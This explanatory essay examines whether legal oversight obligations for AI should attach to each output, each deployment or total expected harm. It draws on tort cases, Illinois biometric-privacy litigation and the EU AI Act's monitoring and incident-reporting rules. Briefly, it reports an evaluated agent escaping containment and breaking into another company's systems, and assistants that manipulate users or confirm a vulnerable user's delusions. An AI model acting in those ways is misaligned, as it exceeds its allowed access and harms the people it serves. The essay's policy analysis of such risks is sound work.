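# Should oversight obligations scale with how much an AI system produces?

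## Duties, outputs and the arithmetic of scale

An oversight obligation is a legal duty to check, monitor, report on or correct what a system does. Restaurants, airlines and drug makers have had such duties for decades, but legislators and courts still have to choose a measure for setting them for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system may produce anywhere from a few hundred to several billion outputs a day, meaning answers, images, decisions or actions. Legislators and courts also have to decide whether an operator whose system produces more outputs owes more oversight, and if so, how much more.

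Very small error rates make the question hard. Suppose one output in a million is harmful, such as a wrong drug dose or a false accusation against a real person. An organisation that produces a thousand outputs has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one harmful output. At a million outputs, the chance is 63%. At a billion, the organisation should expect about a thousand harmful outputs, even though the system is no worse and each answer carries the same risk for the user.

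### The two formulas

Let N be the number of outputs, p the error rate (the share of outputs that are harmful) and H the average harm that one harmful output does. Then:

Expected total harm = N × p × H

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Any single output is harmless with probability 1 − p, so N outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one is harmful. The results below use one in a million for p and an arbitrary $100 for H.

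| Outputs (N) | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | $0.10 |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | $100 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | $100,000 |

In the middle row, a million outputs contain one harmful output on average, but some batches of a million contain two or three, and about 37% contain none. Chance variation matters much less at a billion outputs, where the count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. An operator of that size can therefore forecast how many failures it will have quite well, without knowing which users they will affect.

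The chance formula holds only if failures are independent. It does not hold for correlated failures, which share a cause, such as a defect in one model that everybody uses. The formula for expected total harm does not need independence, but H is an average, so it does not show how the harm is distributed. An average of $100 could describe a thousand people who each lose $100, or 999 who lose almost nothing and one who loses $100,000.

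Both formulas also treat scale as multiplication. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, define scale as the relationship between the amount of an activity and its costs and benefits. They distinguish "scale is more", where the same kind of harm grows with the activity, though perhaps not linearly, from "scale is different", where new kinds of harm appear. For example, a few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but enough of them change what it is like to walk in the neighbourhood. N × p × H is a reasonable starting point, but it covers only the simplest version of "scale is more", in which p and H stay constant as N rises.

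### Care, negligence and strict liability

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A driver owes this duty to a cyclist in the next lane, even if the two have never met. Negligence is failing to take those precautions and causing harm as a result, as when the driver reads a text message and hits the cyclist. If a well-maintained tyre bursts without warning and the car swerves into the cyclist, the driver has probably not been negligent.

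Strict liability drops the question of care. Somebody who keeps a tiger pays for the mauling, however good the fence was.

A company can breach an oversight obligation before anyone gets hurt. A bus company that must inspect its brakes every month breaks the law by skipping an inspection, even if the brakes never fail. In practice this duty overlaps with the duty not to injure people through negligence, since a court may treat the skipped inspection as evidence of negligence after a crash, but a company can breach one without breaching the other.

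The American appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) gave the best-known answer to how much precaution is reasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the crew of a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of a row of barges, and soon afterwards six of them broke adrift. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking because the attendant had left twenty-one hours before the accident. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Company, should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended.

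Hand replied that the owner's duty depends on three things: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, that is, if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. For example, if there is one chance in a thousand that a customer will slip on a shop's icy doorstep today and suffer a $10,000 injury, the expected harm is $10, and a shopkeeper who won't spend $3 on grit is negligent. In the harbour case, the Conners Company could recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking.

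Hand declined to set a general rule about when a barge needs an attendant, because the danger varies with time and place. It is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly moving barges. His holding covered only working hours in daylight. Negligence law therefore already has duties that vary with circumstances, and the volume of an AI system's output could be one of those circumstances.

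The other feature is the unit the formula is applied to. Hand was weighing one barge and one absence, and had no reason to ask what the owner of ten thousand barges would owe. B, P and L can describe a single output or a year's worth, but all three must use the same unit. Comparing the cost of checking one answer with the expected harm from a billion would make almost every operator look negligent, and comparing the cost of checking a billion with the expected harm from one would make none look negligent. How the formula's result changes as volume grows depends on which precautions an operator pays for once and which it pays for with every output.

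### How much AI systems produce

The numbers in the bottom row of the table are plausible. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company's products, chiefly the chatbot ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, up from the 900 million CTV News reported for late February. Google's rival, Gemini, had 950 million monthly users by July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, though a monthly count is always higher than a weekly count of the same service.

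Figures for outputs are harder to find than figures for users. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports more than 20 billion ChatGPT messages a week and 900 million weekly users, or roughly 22 messages each. If that ratio still holds, 1.2 billion users now send nearly 27 billion messages a week. The ratio may have changed, because OpenAI says that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*), which raises it, while a rush of newcomers lowers it. ChatGPT users also generate 1.5 billion images a week, according to *OpenAI* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI product lead.

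If an AI system gave one answer to each of 20 billion messages a week, and one in a million of those answers were harmful, it would produce 20,000 harmful answers a week, or about two a minute. But a user who sent it 22 messages a week would get about 1,150 answers a year and have roughly a 0.1% chance of receiving a harmful one that year.

The one-in-a-million rate was chosen for convenience, and the existing measurements are hard to use as values of p. Hilbert cites a pooled analysis of 151 audits in which 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. That is tens of thousands of times the illustrative rate, but it concerns recommendation systems, and "potentially harmful" is a broad category. Hilbert also discusses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, which at the volumes above means 630,000 people and 2 million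 messages every week. Because users write those messages, the estimate shows how often a bad answer could do serious damage, not how often ChatGPT gives one. Hilbert treats every reported number as a minimum because no system yet tracks the harms of AI.

Hilbert then argues that the law goes by absolute numbers rather than percentages, and gives treason as an example. There have been fewer than forty American prosecutions for treason in over two centuries, yet nobody thinks the crime too rare to bother with. This is right about whether a harm counts, but it gives little help with how much an operator must spend to prevent the next one, which is what the disagreement over volume is about.

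The numbers are likely to rise further with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own by, for example, running code or sending messages. By late September, more than 35 million people a week used OpenAI's two work products, ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of OpenAI's users, but a single task can involve thousands of actions. Hilbert describes an incident in which an agent under evaluation escaped its containment and broke into another company's systems. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 actions from four and a half days, or nearly three a minute.

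Supply is growing quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in its *Data Insights* series on 18 November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, agent capacity doubles about every five and a half months. Capacity only limits use, so agents did not necessarily take 4.6 times as many actions. Epoch AI found faster growth in use at OpenAI, where the value of the coding-agent work that the company's own researchers commission has recently been doubling roughly every month. These researchers are a small and unusual group, with more access to agents and more reason to use them than almost anyone else.

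Any rule that depends on volume needs an agreed way of counting, and the public figures suggest that nobody has one. OpenAI says that ChatGPT handles about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company has not explained how it made the comparison. Google's parent company has spoken of some five trillion searches a year, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. A fifth of that is nearly 20 billion a week, about as many as *all* the ChatGPT messages in Hilbert's count. Traffic may have grown a great deal since that count, or the companies may be counting different things. A regulator who wrote "one billion outputs a month" into a statute would have to say whether a thirty-message conversation is one output or thirty, and whether an agent's 17,600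 actions are 17,600 outputs or one.

### Four answers and two questions

Lawmakers could attach the obligation to any of four things:

- **Each output.** The operator owes the same care for every output, whether it is the first or the billionth.
- **Each deployment.** The obligation arises when an organisation puts a system into service for a particular use, and its content depends on that use.
- **Expected total harm.** The obligation grows with N × p × H, so that more outputs, more frequent errors or worse errors all call for more oversight.
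- **Capability or developer.** The obligation depends on what the system can do, or on who built it, whatever the volume.

People who debate these positions often conflate two questions: how careful an operator must be with each output, and how much oversight the whole operation needs. A village pharmacist and a national chain owe every customer the same check that the tablets match the prescription. Nobody expects the village pharmacist to employ analysts who compare dispensing errors across branches, but it would be natural to require that of the chain. Requiring equal care for each prescription is therefore compatible with requiring more oversight of the chain.

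A good argument about individual outputs may not settle how much oversight a system needs. Even if the billionth user deserves exactly as much care as the first, the operator may still have to run a monitoring team. Likewise, a thousand injured people do not prove that the operator was careless with any one of them, since even a very good system would injure some people over a billion outputs.

Some faults are also hard to see in a single output. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Each user's loss can look too trivial to take to court, and the problem becomes clearer when someone looks at all the users together. Even a careful reviewer who examined those transactions one at a time might pass every one.

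## The case for a duty that attaches to each output

On the per-output view, the operator of an AI system owes reasonable care over each output to anyone that output could hurt, whatever the system's error rate and however many users it has. When a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a feverish child, the number of other answers the chatbot gives that day makes no difference to the child, so on this view it should not change the operator's duty.

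The duty is one of reasonable care, not strict liability, so an operator that takes every sensible precaution and still gets an occasional dose wrong has not breached it. This distinction will probably never come up for an operator with a thousand outputs, but with a billion, it could decide whether the operator has to compensate a thousand people or none.

### The individual claim

The oldest argument for the view comes from how courts decide who can sue. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a man onto a moving train knocked a parcel out of his arms. It contained fireworks, and the explosion brought down a set of scales on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance along the platform. New York's highest court rejected her claim, holding that even if the guards had been careless with the man's parcel, they had not wronged her, because they had no reason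 to foresee any danger to someone standing where she was.

The legal theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend a general view of this kind, which they call civil recourse. They argue that a tort is a wrong one person does to another, and that the courts give the victim a way to hold the wrongdoer accountable. If they are right, an operator cannot answer the parent of a poisoned child by pointing to the 999,999 people who got good advice, and the parent cannot enlarge the claim by pointing to other victims.

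Besides treason, Hilbert gives hijacking as an example of a harm that matters however rare it is. Hijackers have seized roughly 0.00005% of American flights, or 256 since 1961, and few people think this too rare to justify screening passengers. But the example supports the individual claim less than it seems. Mandatory screening began in 1973, after a wave of dozens of hijackings a year. Every passenger had a claim to a safe flight before then, and regulators probably decided to pay for the scanners because there had been so many hijackings.

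Hilbert's main theory also fits awkwardly with a duty that attaches to each output. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker doesn't choose which face comes up on a given roll, but does choose the die, and so is responsible for the spread of possible results, including the rare bad ones. Someone hurt by one roll still has a claim, but to show that the maker was careless, they will need evidence about the die itself.

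*Garcia v. Character Technologies* followed this pattern. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage, and allowed claims that treated the app as a product. Nobody at the company had chosen the words the boy read. Hilbert holds the company responsible because it designed a persona for intimate engagement and offered it to vulnerable users without safeguards, and those choices affected every user. The choices also seem to have been avoidable, since models' scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on KORA, a child-safety benchmark Hilbert cites.

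### Small systems and large ones

Suppose two hospitals use AI to draft the instructions that patients take home. One discharges 300 patients a month and the other 30,000. If the duty of care for each draft rose with volume, the smaller hospital could lawfully check its drafts less thoroughly, and its patients would have less protection for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

The Hand formula supports equal treatment when the precaution is one that the operator pays for with every output. Let c be the cost of checking one output, and assume for simplicity that the check catches every error. Checking all N outputs costs N × c and prevents expected harm of N × p × H, so leaving out the check is negligent if:

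N × c < N × p × H

N cancels from both sides, which leaves c < p × H. If one draft in 500 contains an error, and the average error does $2,000 of harm, the expected harm is $4 a draft. Both hospitals must then pay for a nurse's check if it costs $3, but not if it costs $5.

N does not cancel for one-time precautions such as a test programme, because their cost is fixed while the expected harm grows with N. A $50,000 test is easy to justify for the large hospital, which faces $120,000 of expected harm a month, but hard to justify for the small one, which faces $1,200. Even someone who believes in equal care might therefore excuse the small hospital from tests that the large one has to run. Defenders of the per-output view can reply that the small hospital should either buy a system that its vendor has already tested, with the cost spread over all the vendor's customers, or not use one.

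Volume also multiplies a system's benefits. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the expected harm is a hundredth of a cent per output. If the average output is worth one cent to its user, a thousand outputs produce $10 of benefit and 10 cents of harm, and a billion produce $10 million of benefit and $100,000 of harm. The ratio is a hundred to one in both cases, so higher volume alone does not make the activity worse.

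A high ratio of benefit to harm doesn't prove that the operator was careful. If a $20,000 fix would halve $100,000 of harm, the operator should make it, however large the benefits. The benefits also go mostly to people other than those harmed. A parent whose child got the wrong dose gains nothing from a stranger's improved cover letter. If a low error rate doesn't excuse an injury, a large total benefit doesn't either. To be consistent, a defender of the per-output view must hold that volume neither excuses a harm nor makes it worse.

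### One wrong answer

The best-known decision about a single chatbot answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the refund. After months of emails, Air Canada had offered only a $200 coupon.

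The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The airline had to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

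The decision does not record how many questions the chatbot had answered, or how many it had got right. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and could not explain why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another. That was enough for the tribunal to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care. An airline with good test records might have had a stronger defence, but if courts routinely infer carelessness from one wrong answer, the duty will be close to strict liability in practice. *Moffatt* is weak authority for that inference. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis of the problem.

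In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A single correction could then have protected every bereaved customer who later asked the same question. A tribunal judging one answer to one customer has little reason to ask whether the airline made that correction.

The tribunal also seems to have made a small mistake. The two fares in its decision add up to $1,640.36, but it used a total of $1,630.36, which left Moffatt ten dollars short, an amount hardly anyone would go to court over.

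### Losses too small to sue over

Many of the harms that AI systems do will be small. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the claimant paid $125 in tribunal fees and got them back by winning. Someone who had lost $20 because of the same airline's chatbot would have had to risk $125 to recover it. A case about why an AI system went wrong can cost far more, since the claimant may need expert witnesses and access to the operator's records. An operator could therefore breach its duty to a million people, costing each of them $20, and face almost no claims.

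Class actions are the usual American remedy. One person, or a few, sue on behalf of everyone with the same kind of claim, and the result binds the whole group. No individual could sensibly pay for a $2 million technical investigation, but it costs $2 each when a million people share it. A judge must first certify the class, which for money claims generally means finding that the questions members have in common outweigh those that differ between them.

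Automation often makes it easier to certify a class action. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women who had worked for Walmart sue together for discrimination, largely because thousands of local managers had made the decisions about pay and promotion. If one algorithm had made those decisions, the women could have challenged that algorithm. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the certification of a class of people who had used Amazon's virtual try-on feature, which allegedly captured their facial data. The court found that common questions about Amazon's liability predominated over individual ones (Illinois State Bar Association, *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc*, 2026).

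Chatbots are harder to deal with because they personalise their answers. If ten thousand travellers sued an airline over its chatbot, a court might need to know what the chatbot told each of them, whether they relied on it and what they would otherwise have done. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so two travellers who typed the same question could get different replies. The airline's logs might show what the chatbot wrote, and another AI system could sort through them quickly. But they would not show whether each traveller believed the chatbot, and American courts have been wary of using statistics to decide many individual claims at once.

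A class action can fail even when the company treated everyone alike. Clearview AI copied people's photos from the internet to improve its facial recognition technology, and agreed to settle their privacy claims. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out approval of the settlement. According to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026), in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*, it did so because the nationwide class and the state sub-classes did not have separate representatives.

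Claimants can avoid some of these differences by suing over an earlier company decision that affected everyone, such as how to train the model or whether to release it with a warning. Legislators can help by writing statutes under which a violation does not depend on what later happened to each person. Both solutions make the content of individual outputs irrelevant, so they fit poorly with a duty that attaches to each output.

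### Paying by the scan

Illinois passed a statute of this kind, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, in 2008. Before a company collects a person's fingerprint or face scan, it must tell them that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get a written release. People who sue successfully can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one without proving any loss, or their actual loss if it is greater. The lawsuits under the act are relevant here, though most don't involve chatbots, because the legislature set damages for each violation and machines then produced the violations.

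Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle. Employees had to scan a finger to see their pay stubs or use a computer, and an outside company verified each scan. Cothron alleged that White Castle did not ask for consent until 2018. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court of Illinois held by four votes to three that a new claim arose with every scan and every transmission to the outside company, not only with the first scan.

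White Castle estimated that damages for as many as 9,500 current and former employees could exceed $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or roughly 1,800 violations at $1,000 each. Someone who scanned a finger once every working day would reach that number in about seven years, or half that time if each scan also counted as a disclosure to the outside company.

The judges disagreed about whether repetition does any harm. Justice Overstreet, for the dissenters, argued that employees lose control of a fingerprint only once, because later scans compare the finger with a copy the company already has. The majority held that the violation itself is the injury. It also accepted that a company already in breach would have little reason to stop if further violations cost it nothing. The majority is more convincing about this incentive than about the harm, where Overstreet has the better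 argument. The majority added that trial judges could award less than the full amount, and suggested that the legislature clarify its intentions.

In 2024 the legislature amended the act so that a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits a single violation, and that person can recover once at most. For 9,500 employees this would come to between $9.5 million and $47.5 million, or up to twice as much if a court allowed one recovery for collecting the data and another for disclosing it. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the limit to cases already pending when the amendment took effect, as Wernick reports in *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively*. The state's appellate courts had not addressed the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies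 Retroactively*, and they could still disagree.

Damages can be enormous even when courts count people instead of scans. In June 2026 a federal judge certified a class action against Apple over the way its Photos app scans faces. The class could include as many as 6.5 million people, and damages could be between $6.5 billion and $32.5 billion, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Young (2026) reports in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that the Seventh Circuit then rejected Apple's appeal against certification. Apple says it cannot access the face data and does not know who appears in a user's albums.

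The outcome may depend on where the data was stored. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) describes a similar suit against Samsung that failed because the face templates stayed on users' devices and the claimants had not plausibly alleged that Samsung controlled them. The claimants in the Apple case allege that Apple also stored faceprints on its servers. If they cannot prove it, Apple could owe nothing, no matter how many faces the app has scanned.

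A fixed penalty multiplied by machine volume matches the harm only if the penalty equals the average harm per violation. In the earlier illustration, ChatGPT gives 20,000 harmful answers a week with an average harm of $100, or $2 million in total. A $1,000 penalty for each answer would cost the operator $20 million a week, ten times the harm, while a $10 penalty would cost it a tenth of the harm. The same mismatch occurs with a clerk who makes three mistakes a year, but it is too small for anyone to notice. With White Castle's scans, the mismatch also grew over time, because the penalties kept adding up after most of the harm had been done.

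Defenders of the per-output view can answer that Illinois chose a bad remedy for a reasonable duty. *Moffatt* also concerned a duty over a single output, but the damages were Moffatt's actual loss. If every victim of carelessness recovered their actual loss, total damages would rise with the harm without anyone having to set a penalty. In its April ruling, the Seventh Circuit held that the Illinois amendment changed the damages available but not the standards of liability. The act also allows injunctions, so a court can order a company to stop scanning even when further scans would add nothing to the damages.

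This answer relies on victims recovering their losses, and people who lose $20 mostly won't. Hilbert points to the American vaccine compensation programme as a possible model. A tax on every dose funds the programme, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on AI of a hundredth of a cent per output would raise $100,000 from a billion outputs, which equals the expected harm in the earlier example. But at a flat rate, careless operators would pay no more per output than careful ones. To set a fairer rate, the fund's managers would have to compare how often each system goes wrong in the work its operator gives it, and they cannot learn that from a single output.

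## The case for a duty that attaches to each deployment

On the per-deployment view, an organisation takes on an oversight obligation when it puts an AI system into service for a particular use. It has to work out beforehand what could go wrong and test for it, then monitor the system and correct the faults it finds. How much it must do depends on the use. A hospital has to do very little to oversee a language model that suggests canteen menus, but much more if it uses the same model to draft discharge instructions, even if the model produces more menus than instructions.

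A patient who gets the wrong dose because of an AI-written draft can still sue over that draft. The oversight obligation covers what the hospital should have been doing in the months before.

### Choices that cover every output

People make most of the decisions that determine whether an AI system's output is safe before the system produces it. They choose the model, the documents it can consult and the questions it hands over to a human. They make no new choices when a patient asks it about a dose during the night. In the Air Canada case, a test comparing the chatbot's answers about bereavement fares with the airline's own page would probably have caught the mistake before Jake Moffatt asked about them.

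One defect can also repeat across a system's outputs. Suppose the hospital discharges 30,000 patients a month, and its drafting system misreads the abbreviation for micrograms as milligrams, a thousandfold error. If the abbreviation comes up in one draft in 200, the system will make the mistake 150 times a month. Nurses who check every draft might catch all 150, and the hospital would have met its duty to each patient, but it would be relying on the nurses never to miss one. A duty that attaches to the deployment requires correcting the system itself, which would remove the error with a single change.

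Other faults are visible only in pooled records. Suppose an employer's screening system shortlists 30% of men and 24% of equally qualified women. A woman it rejects learns almost nothing about this gap from her rejection, because the system rejects most men too. With 100 applicants of each sex, the gap is 6 people, and a fair system would produce a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time. With 1,000 of each, the gap is 60, which would happen by chance well under 1% of the time. Someone has to pool the records and check them, and a duty that covered only individual rejections would not require that.

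### The duty to know

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, turns this point about records into a duty. A fiduciary is someone who exercises judgement over the interests of a person who cannot easily protect them, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant can become a fiduciary, because it controls how the assistant behaves while users come to rely on it over weeks or months. Fiduciaries owe loyalty, good faith, candour and care, and care includes finding out what they need to know to judge well. A developer that could detect a growing pattern of harm but doesn't therefore breaches its duty of care, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

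One of Lange's examples is a user prone to delusions whose assistant keeps confirming them. Each reply may look supportive, and a user who reads one exchange at a time would struggle to notice a decline that takes months. The developer can see the decline in that user's history alone, but it needs many users' records to tell whether the assistant is contributing to it or the user would have got worse anyway.

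One objection is that monitoring may cost too much. Lange accepts that fiduciaries only have to make reasonable inquiries, but would not let developers decide for themselves what is reasonable. A developer that calls monitoring too expensive would have to open its cost models to reviewers who have no commercial ties to it and are free to publish what they find.

Privacy is a harder problem. To detect what users cannot see, a developer has to watch them more closely, and Lange concedes that this gives it power over them. A developer might also design its system so that it cannot read conversations. Lange would allow this if the purpose is to protect privacy, but not if it is to avoid finding out about harm. That test will be difficult to apply, since a company can easily have both motives and will record only the first.

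Lange is making a moral argument about how developers should organise themselves, not describing a duty that courts already enforce. The duty covers only extended relationships, so a chatbot that answers one question about air fares probably falls outside it. Where the duty applies, the developer owes users more if the assistant invites more reliance, for example by offering companionship or encouraging people to confide in it. The number of users isn't a factor. The developer of a companion app with 500 users would owe them closer attention than the developer of a productivity assistant would owe its 50 million users. However, 500 people may be too few to reveal the pattern the developer is supposed to find.

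### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to writing the per-deployment view into law. Its most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

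The Act divides most obligations between two parties. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it for non-personal purposes. A hospital that buys a triage system is a deployer, and the company that sells it is the provider.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Four articles contain most of the oversight obligations:

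| Article | Who must act | Main duty | What the duty varies with | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14: human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it | Risk, autonomy and context of use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26: deployer duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs | Nothing, for the core duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
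| 72: post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use | The technology and its risks | 2 August 2026 |
| 73: incident reporting | Provider | Report every serious incident | Severity, which shortens the deadline | 2 August 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the date for Articles 72 and 73, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. This may have little practical effect yet, because the Omnibus did postpone the provisions that define a high-risk system, and a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until they apply.

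None of the four articles mentions the number of outputs or users. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". According to its *Article 72* page, monitoring must likewise be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks. Whether volume counts therefore depends on what "risk" means. Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight* reproduces the Act's definition, which is the probability of harm combined with its severity.

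This leaves open which probability counts. Volume makes no difference to the probability that a single output does harm. It does raise the probability that the deployment harms anyone at all, but only up to a point. At the one-in-a-million error rate used earlier, that probability is above 99.9% at ten million outputs. By this measure, a system with ten billion outputs would be almost no riskier than one with ten million, despite doing a thousand times as much harm. The duty would keep growing only if regulators took "severity" to mean the total harm from the deployment.

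Article 26 imposes the same core duties whatever the level of risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, every deployer must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and suspend a system it has reason to think presents a serious enough risk. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Bauer (2026) points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators can check whether a company has appointed and trained someone far more easily than whether that person could overrule the system.

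Two of the four articles also contain duties that attach to single outputs, both for biometric identification. Under Article 14, two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric match before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Article 26 requires police to document each use of a system that identifies people from recordings. The drafters seem to have thought per-output checks worthwhile where one false match could lead to an arrest, but too burdensome to require everywhere.

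Under Article 73, one serious incident is enough to trigger a report. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers generally have 15 days to report, but 10 days after a death and two days for a "widespread infringement" or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The category of widespread infringement is the closest the four articles come to mentioning scale. The Act's definition, quoted in draft guidelines on incident reporting (European Commission, 2025), covers breaches of EU law that harm, or are likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals, and it also depends on how many member states the breach affects. A breach that harmed 50,000 people in one city might therefore not qualify, even though a smaller one spread over three countries might.

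A fixed list of duties can still produce more work as output grows. If one output in 10 million causes a serious incident, a provider with 10 million outputs a year will file about one report annually, and a provider with a billion will file about a hundred. After each report, the provider must also investigate and take corrective action. But the Act does not clearly require the larger provider to have tested its system more thoroughly before the first incident.

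### A hundred patients and 900 million users

A clinic that uses AI to triage 100 emergency patients would have the same deployer duties as a health service that uses it to triage 900 million. If the minimum programme costs $40,000 a year, the clinic pays $400 per patient and the health service pays less than a hundredth of a cent. The same duties could easily be too burdensome for the clinic and too lax for the health service.

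The clinic might face more duties than a much larger operator. The high-risk list depends on intended use, so a general-purpose chatbot with 900 million users, as ChatGPT had in February, does not become high-risk just because so many people use it. Its developer does have duties under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

The usual reply, that the proportionality clauses let regulators expect more of the health service, is probably right. A regulator could reasonably decide that 900 million patients create more risk than 100, but another could read the same words as referring to the danger to each patient. The Commission could settle the question, at least for providers, in the guidance on post-market monitoring plans that it has to publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules apply.

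Where the Act adjusts duties to size, it uses the size of the organisation rather than its output. Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system (internal procedures for testing, documentation and so on) in proportion to the size of their organisation. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies comply with parts of this requirement in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. This helps companies with few staff, but a software company with forty employees can serve 50 million people. Under the Omnibus, simplification must not lower the level of protection. That limits the harm simplification can do, but doesn't make the duties depend on the number of users.

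User numbers do affect who supervises a system. If it is part of a very large online platform or search engine, the Commission's AI Office replaces national authorities as its supervisor under the Act. The Omnibus justifies this partly by the reach of such platforms and their potential to cause large societal harms. The same reasoning would support placing heavier duties on their operators, but this change affects only which regulator supervises the system.

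The transitional rules depend least on volume. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could sell one copy in November 2027 and a million of the same design in 2028, and the high-risk rules would not apply to any of them. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

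This is hard to defend even on the per-deployment view. A single assessment can cover a million identical copies because they share the same defects, but here there may have been no assessment. The gap may close fairly quickly, since CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently. When the report came out in June, the AI Office was still working on guidelines about which changes count as substantial modifications, the test for when someone who alters a system takes over the provider's duties.

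### One model in thousands of deployments

Suppose 5,000 clinics use systems built on the same model, each producing 2,000 outputs a year, and the model confuses two drug names once in every 100,000 outputs. A clinic that monitored its own system perfectly would see the mistake about once in 50 years, even though it would happen 100 times a year across all the clinics.

Article 72 solves this if one company provides all the systems, because it requires providers to monitor performance using data that may come from deployers. But if 500 companies each supply ten clinics, each company will see the mistake about once in five years and may well dismiss it as a fluke. Only the developer of the underlying model could connect the cases, and only if it received the reports.

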